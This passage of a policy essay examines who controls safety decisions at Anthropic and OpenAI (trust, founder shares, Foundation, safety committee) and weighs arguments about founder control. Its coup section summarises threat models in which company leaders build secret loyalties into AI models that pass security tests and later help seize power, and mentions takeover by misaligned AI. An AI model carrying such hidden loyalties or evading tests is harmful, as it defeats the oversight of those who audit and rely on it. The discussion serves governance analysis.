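The trust has little power to make safety decisions itself. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. But loops found a weaker power in the charter in force before the IPO. The trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and could then ask its directors to stop the transfer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does give the trust a direct veto in one case, when the argument for going ahead with a model rests heavily on marginal risk.

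The trust therefore works mainly through its four directors, and it needs all four for a majority. According to Zinner, one of those seats requires an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval can keep the trust at three directors, the same number that the founders' votes elect, by rejecting its candidates.

An empty board seat could favor the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the charter that loops examined, he could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. With three directors on each side, the trust's directors could not have halted a release if the other three opposed the halt. If the charter adopted at the IPO kept this rule, the trust would lose control of the board during a long vacancy, even though its legal rights would not change.

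The trust is much stronger when all its seats are filled, because its directors can then outvote the founders' directors and dismiss the chief executive. The Class F share gives the founders no way to remove the trust's directors. As of October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, were directors elected by the trust.

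### How the founders and employees could overrule the trust

Shareholders have been able to override the trust since 2023. Anthropic's original announcement described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check the exact terms. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the charter, which required the trust's consent to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock. The override was presumably in the trust agreement.

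Under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus in detail. The employees would probably vote through their Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a short list of matters. Investors apparently no longer need to agree, whereas in 2023 a supermajority of shareholders would have had to include many of them.

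This makes the override harder for investors to use against the trust and easier for insiders. The trust's remaining protection depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need and how independently employees would vote. The founders are among the executives who decide employees' pay and promotion, and many employees own stock that gains value when products succeed. But Anthropic's staff also includes safety researchers, who may be the most alarmed by a reckless release. If the founders had to win a real vote among employees, they would have to argue openly for overruling the trust, which would alert the public to the dispute.

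Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The founders' votes elect only three directors, so their board votes alone don't support that conclusion. The prediction is reasonable if the trust's directors expect to lose any open fight and would therefore avoid starting one. No such fight has happened in public, so the strength of the override is untested.

Each side can also block most structural changes. Delaware law generally requires a board to approve a merger or charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors could stop a proposal at the board, and the founders could defeat it in the shareholder vote. A sale of Anthropic to a less cautious company would therefore normally need the support of both.

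Outsiders learned most of these rules only in the final weeks before the IPO. On October 7, the charter was public but three important contracts were not: the trust agreement, a voting agreement that bound the trust, and an agreement on investors' rights. loops argued that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On October 22, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, disclosing the powers of each share class and the procedure for choosing trustees.

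### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

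Later share sales have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage stake, but its control of the board comes from special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and to remove any of them at any time. The Foundation thus had 26% of the equity but all the votes in elections for directors, a voting gap of 74 percentage points. That is wider than the gap at any of the founder-controlled companies, although the Foundation's directors cannot keep the profits on its shares for themselves.

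The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. A higher share price means more money for its charitable work, and the warrant rewards very fast growth. The Foundation may therefore lose a lot of money by delaying a profitable model.

### The agreement with California's attorney general

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained similar terms. Several of the terms directly concern safety decisions.

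OpenAI Group's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, under which Anthropic's directors balance the two. OpenAI's rule still leaves room for judgment, because a director can sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly serves the mission.

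The agreement also keeps the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before release and can halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but may not serve on the board. Kolter testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, which suggests that it takes part in real decisions. It is less clear whether OpenAI's management has ever refused such a request and forced the committee to use its full authority.

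The committee is less separate from the company than its place in the Foundation suggests. When the restructuring closed, three of its four members also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, the fourth, was the only Foundation director who did not. Altman sat on both boards but not on the committee. The agreement gave OpenAI one year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, did not serve on the company's board.

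The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is hard to use because the two boards share so many members. Most of the people voting on a removal would be voting to dismiss themselves. If they thought a release was too dangerous, they could stop it as the company's directors. The removal power would matter most if the two boards had different members and disagreed.

The Foundation's directors, like Anthropic's trustees, choose their own successors, so neither investors nor the public elects them. The two attorneys general provide some outside supervision, because they can investigate a charity and take it to court if its directors neglect its purpose. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. The attorneys general would probably act too slowly to stop a particular release, and their agreements don't give them a role in approving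 models.

### Altman's role and the IPO

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, gave the chief executive, or someone he designated, the final decision on releasing a model. That person also decided whether to accept any remaining risk and could reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board could reverse that person's decision.

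Altman has less formal power than Dario Amodei over who sits on the board, though perhaps more over releases. He has no votes to choose any of OpenAI's directors, while Amodei shares in directing a majority of the votes for three of Anthropic's board seats. But Amodei makes release decisions together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's 2025 framework did not require Altman to get anyone's agreement. Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023 showed that he also had informal power through the support of employees and investors.

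OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus, so the voting terms of any IPO are unknown. It could sell ordinary shares to the public without weakening the Foundation, because those shares don't elect directors. Giving Altman a founder's share like Anthropic's Class F would be harder, because any votes for directors would conflict with the Foundation's sole right to appoint them, which was a condition of the restructuring. OpenAI could still give him votes on other matters, such as mergers.

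### Who could stop a release

Suppose that the chief executive of each company wanted to release a model that its safety staff considered too dangerous.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or his designee, under the 2025 framework |
| Who could halt the release directly | A majority of the board; also the trust, if the case for release rests heavily on marginal risk | The Foundation's safety committee, or a majority of OpenAI Group's board |
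| Who could dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | A majority of OpenAI Group's board |
| Who could replace the directors | The trust for four seats; the founders' votes for three | The Foundation for every seat |
| What public or outside shareholders could do | Nothing by vote, unless the founders deadlock or Class F lapses, and then only for three seats | They have no vote for directors |

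At OpenAI, a committee of four people could stop the release without dismissing anyone or changing the board. At Anthropic, the trust would usually have to persuade its directors to act. If they refused, it could replace them, but finding new directors and obtaining the additional approval for one seat could easily take longer than the few days or weeks before a planned release.

Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of being separate from the board they supervise. They have no board seats to lose if they remove a director, and they did not take part in the decision they are reviewing. At least when OpenAI's restructuring closed, most members of its safety committee also helped govern the company that wanted to sell the model.

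The founders' votes would matter little in the first days of such a dispute. Four of Anthropic's seven founders could neither order the board to release a model nor restore a chief executive whom the trust's directors had dismissed. They would need the employees' support to overrule the trust, and organizing a vote of thousands of employees would take time. But the directors would know that the trust could be overruled when they decided whether to stop the release.

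## The case against leaving these decisions to a few people

At each of these companies, a few people can decide whether to release a frontier model, and most of the people it could harm have no say in who decides. Critics object that the people at risk never agreed to this, that one person's misjudgment can go uncorrected, and that control over very capable AI could turn into political power. Several founders have also warned against giving one person so much control.

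### The people at risk had no say

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI release to a taxi ride. A driver waiting at an opening drawbridge asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 at the time of writing, had sought consent from almost nobody else on Earth.

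Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. Many people dispute that figure, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would still be 8,000. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. But the risks of successive releases also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If developers accepted a 2% chance separately for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

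The legitimacy argument has three premises:

1. Releasing a sufficiently capable model exposes people around the world to a risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on others unless they have authorized it, either individually or through a process in which they have a say.
3. The people at risk never authorized the founders to impose it, and they cannot remove them.

If all three are true, a founder who takes the risk wrongs everyone else, even if the release turns out well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's work on domination helps explain why this applies even to a careful founder. In his account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and nobody could stop him. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI companies and defines domination as "arbitrary and unaccountable power". By this standard, a founder's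 good safety record doesn't answer the complaint, because the public still depends on the founder's continued goodwill.

Founders' expertise doesn't entitle them to make these decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of assuming that whoever knows best is entitled to give orders. Users' acceptance of the terms of service doesn't give founders that right either. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that users have no authority to accept burdens on behalf of other people. For example, a ChatGPT subscriber cannot consent to a risk for a neighbor who has never used it.

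In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting the US military's demands more forcefully than any other major AI company had resisted a government. But he says the decision about whether AI should help choose bombing targets should not "depend on the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants it settled through legislatures, treaties and the public.

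Even if a thoughtful company is the best candidate available to make these decisions, Abiri argues, it can explain its reasons in great detail without giving the public any power over the outcome. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner organization asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half, so the public would probably make somewhat different choices from the company. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. But the participants had no authority over Anthropic's later models, and Americans cannot consent for everyone else.

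The premise about authorization also has a problem. In medicine, informed consent gives every patient the right to refuse. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a similar veto over large engineering projects would halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but says nothing like this exists. Even a perfect American election would leave out about 96% of the world's population.

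If Mark Zuckerberg gave up his extra votes, power at Meta would pass to its other investors in proportion to their shares, and members of the public who own no shares would have no more say than before. The legitimacy argument therefore counts against Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, almost as much as against Meta. It also counts against the mission bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose members choose their own successors.

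Founder control makes the problem somewhat worse. Pettit is concerned with power that nobody can check, and a board that can dismiss its chief executive is a check even if the public didn't elect it. But the argument mainly supports public authority over AI companies, and only weakly supports transferring votes from founders to investors.

### Uncorrected mistakes

A well-meaning founder can still underestimate a danger, and directors whom the founder can replace are poorly placed to correct the mistake.

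The usual reference on this subject is a model of several people who can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, suppose that *N* people each estimate the value of a project, and that everyone wants to go ahead only if the value is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the project is in fact harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is:

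**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

Suppose that five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone could download it, and each independently estimates the value of releasing it. If the true value is −1 and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial. The chance that at least one releases the model is 29% with two developers, 50% with four and 58% with five. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish and their estimates are correct on average. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

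The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to a single controller, although people sometimes cite it as an argument against founder control. If only one person in the world could release the model, the chance of a wrong release would be 16%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest member of the group decide. The rule removes the curse, but nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes, and that lack of correction is the better argument against founder control. The table applies the same calculation to five people who judge independently.

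| Decision rule | Chance of approving a harmful project (value −1) | Chance of blocking a beneficial one (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can go ahead | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any one of the five can veto | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A majority vote among five people is wrong about one-fifth as often as one person deciding alone. It approves fewer bad projects and also blocks fewer good ones, so this isn't simply an argument for more caution. Giving every member a veto nearly eliminates harmful approvals, but it also blocks most of the beneficial projects.

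The majority's advantage depends on independent judgment. Directors chosen by a founder, who all read the same report from the founder's staff, are likely to share the founder's mistakes. If all five always made the same error, a majority vote would be no better than one person's decision. Adding directors to a founder-controlled board may therefore do little to prevent mistakes unless they have their own sources of information.

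The curse does apply between companies, since each can release a model without the others' agreement. Removing founder control wouldn't end it, because Microsoft's board can also act alone. But better decisions inside each company would still help. If five founders each decide for their own company, the chance of at least one harmful release is 58%. If each company instead decides by majority vote among five people who judge independently, the chance falls to about 15%.

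Founders could also reduce the danger on their own initiative. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the value to be above 1, instead of above 0. In their example, this reduces the chance of a harmful release by any of the four from 50% to about 9%. To follow this rule, founders must assume that their own optimism may be a mistake. Competition discourages such doubt, because a founder who expects a rival to release a similar model anyway may see little reason to wait.

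Frontier developers probably attract unusually optimistic leaders. Someone who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build would be less likely to found a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar concern about who should vote on a risky project. People who once judged it a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote limited to those with that ability will favor going ahead. AI founders may therefore err more often toward too little caution, whereas in the model errors in both directions are equally likely.

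The model also leaves out self-interest, which can bias a founder who would profit from a release. It applies most clearly to releases of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. A single mistaken developer is then enough to cause the harm. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, although perhaps too late.

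The best objection to this argument is that much historical progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, stresses that the original authors concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most people with access to them. They answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone was useful.

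That answer is only partly convincing, because nobody has counted the successes and failures. The historical objection is strongest for projects whose damage is limited and reversible, because society can benefit from the good ones and abandon the bad ones. It is much weaker for a release that could cause a global catastrophe, since one failure could outweigh many successes.

### From control of a company to political power

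Someone who controls a company doesn't normally control a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that very capable AI could change this. Anyone who wants to seize power by force has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The report describes three routes to power:

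- Political or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their models. The models would pass security tests and then help carry out a coup after armies or governments had adopted them.
- A small group could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking for itself.

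An AI company's leaders would be well placed to build secret loyalties into its AI systems or to keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. If growth speeds up, their company could also turn a temporary lead over its rivals into permanent dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth speeds up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same growth path. If one company is six months behind another and AI capacity doubles every year, the follower has about 71% as much capacity as the leader. If capacity doubles every three months, the follower has only 25%.

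Shareholder votes would not be enough for a coup. Anyone attempting one would also need access to the models, and staff who either helped or failed to notice. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have votes at Alphabet but neither is chief executive, and Altman is a chief executive who lacks voting control. Voting control adds to the danger because it weakens the people who might discover the plan and stop it. A chief executive whom directors cannot dismiss can choose the head of security, decide who audits the models for hidden loyalties, and stay in charge even if an audit finds them.

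Controlling shareholders have already gained political influence in a more ordinary way. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an essay for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, describes how Delaware changed its corporate law in 2025 after Elon Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate their companies elsewhere. The new law makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over deals in which they have a conflict of interest. The essay greatly overstates Page and Brin's share of Alphabet's votes, at 90%, but this doesn't affect its point about Delaware. Pressing a state for a favorable law is far from a coup, but the people who benefited here were among those the law was supposed to restrain.

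One reply to the coup argument is that it leaves too much unexplained. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts those outcomes must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain one such failure, in which AI systems replace the people who might refuse to take part in a coup. But a company leader would also have to overcome courts, rival developers and the existing armed forces, which seems possible only if governments already depended heavily on that company's models.

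AI models might refuse to help someone concentrate power. Abiri quotes the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, under which the model should not help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. This rule could stop an insider who has access to the finished model but cannot retrain it. It offers less protection against whoever controls training, who could try to remove it. Anthropic also told *Time* that the models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

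Some readers of the coup report replied that hackers might be as great a threat as company leaders. If they are right, reducing a founder's votes would leave much of the danger in place, and spending more on security would matter more. Others discussed whether a human takeover might prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. One participant in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion thought it would probably make one more likely, because a person who relied on AI to seize power would have few humans left to help control the AI. This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet, but it gives people who worry mostly about misaligned AI a reason to care about coups.

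*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Claude Mythos Preview made some kinds of coup more plausible because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. Anthropic restricted the model, which kept it away from many people who might have misused it but also gave Anthropic's staff and a few partners a capability that almost nobody else had. A cautious release policy can therefore increase the chance of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors, so it matters more who supervises the insiders.

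Government control would not necessarily be safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for a US-led public-private partnership that could take over most of the largest training runs, and acknowledges that this would reduce frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". A government already has an army, and an elected leader can use AI to stay in office illegally. The entrenchment argument therefore applies to any unchecked control of very capable AI, whether by a founder or a president. The advantage of an elected government is that courts, a legislature and elections can restrain its leaders, as long as those institutions keep working.

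### Founders' own warnings

In November 2015, before OpenAI had a public name, Altman sent Musk a plan for its governance. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal fight with Musk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the board could instead step in only after the chief executive had decided.

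By 2017, the founders had concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and they were negotiating who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the equity, according to messages from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. In an email that September, he proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appoint three in total. He wrote that this would "unequivocally" give him control at first, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and he would be comfortable with a quarter of the influence.

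Musk's proposal would have let him stop the board from growing for as long as he liked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk would have had four appointees on a board of seven.

On September 20, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They feared that he would keep it as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose.

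Their concerns extended beyond Musk. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. They also objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximize its shareholders' returns didn't match OpenAI's mission.

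Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and its commentary on them is one-sided. OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms, but Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a meeting that day to save the deal, and Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. OpenAI also accuses him of demanding absolute control, although his written proposal described the control as temporary. The full messages are more useful than the commentary and include passages that embarrass OpenAI's own founders.

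Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the company's mission to benefit humanity. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in California found unanimously, after two hours, that he had sued too late. The German broadcaster DW reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

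The jury answered only questions about the time limit, according to the verdict form cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so neither side can cite the verdict as a judgment on who was right about OpenAI's mission or on whether a founder or a nonprofit should control advanced AI. Musk announced the day after the verdict that he would appeal.

Anthropic has also warned about concentrated power, including power held by its own leaders. It has told Claude to refuse the company's own illegitimate requests and has proposed that controls on the most capable models should bind even a chief executive. These company statements don't commit Dario Amodei or the other founders to giving up any votes. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI companies' chief executives, found a similar pattern. The executives concede real risks but present their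 companies as indispensable, and so treat the technology's importance as a reason for private firms to govern it.

These statements are weak evidence that founder control is dangerous. Musk and OpenAI's other founders were bargaining with one another, and they had little to lose by warning about a rival's ambitions. The most credible part of the 2017 email is Brockman and Sutskever's offer to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable", because they would have lost something if it had been accepted. Their warning about Musk also looks stronger now than it did then. In 2017 he said he would be content with a quarter of the votes on a large board, but he now has about 86% of the shareholder votes at SpaceX.

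Founders who sincerely fear concentrated power may still seek it. They can believe that nobody should control frontier AI alone and still think that, if someone must, they would be a better choice than a rival or a group of impatient investors.

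## The case that founder control protects safety from investors

Testing a dangerous model for longer, or not selling it at all, costs money. Supporters of founder control fear that investors would put profit ahead of these precautions. They argue that a founder who can outvote investors is better placed to keep a safety commitment, which is a company's published promise about how it will make safety decisions. The argument has four premises of different kinds.

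| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Safety sometimes costs a company revenue or time. | The business |
| Investors who object to the cost can replace the directors, back a takeover or refuse to provide more money. | Law, for directors and takeovers; markets, for money |
| A founder with most of the votes can stop investors from replacing the directors or selling the company. | Law |
| The founder cares enough about safety to accept the cost. | Character |

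The legal premises are true at Meta and SpaceX, where nobody can replace the directors or approve a merger over the objection of Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. At Anthropic, the founders' special share protects less than it seems to, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes keep investors from filling the other three seats or approving a sale of the company.

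Takeovers are a threat to a company without a controlling shareholder. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In his view, even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to own it, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so much higher than their advisers' valuation of the company. A founder with a majority of the votes can decline to sell. But Gadinis was making a point about public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh the public's interests against a high price, so founder votes are not the only defense against such a bid.

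Corporate law does not ensure that the premise about the founder's character is true. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a founder could keep an expensive commitment if he or she wanted to.

### Plans that investors cannot judge

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani set out a general theory of why founders value control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). An entrepreneur may have a plan that she expects to earn unusually high returns, but investors can't verify this, either because she knows things they don't or because they disagree with her. If they can dismiss her, they may do so before the plan has had time to work, whereas control lets her carry it out. Investors may accept this arrangement because they share the profits in proportion to their stakes if she is right.

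Goshen and Hamdani distinguish these shared profits from benefits that a controller takes for herself, for example by selling her own property to the company at an inflated price. They want the law to police such self-dealing but leave the controller free to run the business as she thinks best.

Henry Ford had this kind of dispute with investors in the Henry Ford Company, who wanted cars to sell while he wanted to keep working on his designs. He left in 1902, and the investors turned the company into Cadillac. Ford later held a majority of the Ford Motor Company and could set its pace himself.

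A safety delay can resemble Ford's dispute. Staff who test a model may find abilities that they can't describe publicly without helping attackers. Investors then see the lost sales but not the full reason for the delay. A founder who controls the shareholder vote doesn't have to persuade them.

The theory fits only some safety decisions, however. Goshen and Hamdani's entrepreneur expects her plan to make all the shareholders richer. Delaying a release could do that if it saves the company from a ruinous lawsuit or from losing its customers' trust. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares and might never be compensated. A founder who delays a release for their sake is spending the other shareholders' money on outsiders. That may well be right, but the investors' hope of profit no longer explains why they would agree to it.

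Another argument for founder control is that it keeps managers accountable. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large companies whose shares were spread among so many small investors that none could supervise the executives. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that a controlling shareholder solves this problem, because one person always has enough votes to dismiss hired executives.

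This describes Alphabet fairly well, since Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold the votes and Sundar Pichai runs the company. It doesn't describe Meta or SpaceX, where the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive. Neither company has a hired chief executive for that shareholder to supervise, and the person Berle and Means would have worried about holds the votes.

Sonnenfeld and Tian also argue that controllers remain committed to their companies even after selling or giving away much of their stock, because most of their wealth and reputation still depends on the business. This should reassure investors who fear neglect, but it weakens the case that a founder will protect safety from investors, because it means the founder wants much the same thing as the investors.

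The history they cite has a similar problem. For years, they write, Wall Street analysts pressed Alphabet to cut spending on long-term projects, including DeepMind. Page and Brin had the votes to ignore them, and Alphabet is now among the leaders in AI. The founders did protect an unpopular, expensive commitment for about a decade, but it was a commitment to developing more capable AI, which eventually paid off for shareholders. This isn't evidence that a founder would bear a similar cost for a safety measure that never paid off.

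### Anthropic's reasons

The Information reported that Anthropic's founders took extra votes before the IPO partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance "novel" and presents its legal form as consistent with its commitment to safety. At the listing, Dario Amodei said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026).

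Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Buyers therefore had notice that short-term results might not come first. They also had notice that they could do little about it, because holders of the publicly traded shares generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", according to a passage of the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes.

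This notice makes the arrangement fairer to investors, because someone who bought at $83 a share can't easily complain later that Anthropic gave up revenue for safety. The notice also gives the directors some protection in practice, since they can point to a warning that every buyer had the chance to read.

Anthropic is less consistent about whether safety costs it money. Its filing also describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC' to promote public good* (2026). If safer models always sold better, investors would want them too, and the founders wouldn't need protection. The case for founder votes depends on safety and revenue sometimes conflicting. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce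 it. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to write that way, but it meant investors heard less about the cost of safety than the founders' own argument implies.

### Musk's condition for building AI at Tesla

In January 2024, Musk said he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes, and threatened to build those products elsewhere otherwise. He explained that with that stake he still couldn't control the company "even if I go bonkers", according to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026).

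Musk wanted enough votes to make removing him hard but not impossible. By early 2026 he had about 11% of Tesla's shares, each with one vote. He would have needed about 2.7 votes per share to hold 25% of the votes with that stake, if everyone else still had one vote per share. Tesla has given him a pay package that could raise his stake to 25% or more over ten years without any high-vote shares.

Musk's demand for about 25% of Tesla's votes rests on a weaker version of the usual argument for founder control. A 25% holder can resist a small group of activist investors, especially when many other shareholders don't vote, but a determined majority could still outvote a founder who became reckless. Musk faces no such limit at SpaceX, where he owns the AI business he had talked of building outside Tesla and only he can approve his own removal.

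The threat also gave Musk a way to bargain without the votes. If Tesla's shareholders refused his terms, they risked losing the AI products they hoped to profit from. A founder whom investors consider irreplaceable can resist them to some extent even with an ordinary stake. Musk said he worried about who would control powerful machines, but he did not promise any particular safety decision in exchange for the votes.

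### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Supporters of founder control can point to DeepMind, whose founders had no controlling votes. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the company to Google in 2014 and asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2019, *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported that an agreement signed at the time of the sale would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never publicly named the board's members.

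The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google rejected the idea, and DeepMind told its staff that spring that the talks were over. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit.

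When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they gave up the power to insist on its independence and could only ask Google for it. If they had kept a majority of the votes in a separate company, Google could not have ended the discussion.

But the owner that turned them down was also controlled by its founders. Page and Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes throughout the negotiations, so they could have supported DeepMind's plan without outside shareholders outvoting them. The case shows that people with votes, founders or not, prevail over people without them. It doesn't show that outside investors defeated a safety measure.

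DeepMind was also making large losses and depended on Google for money and computing power. An independent DeepMind would have had to find both elsewhere, and new investors might have made the same demands of its founders. Even if Google could not overrule them, the founders might not have released models more cautiously, because they would still have had to compete with Google.

### Votes don't raise money

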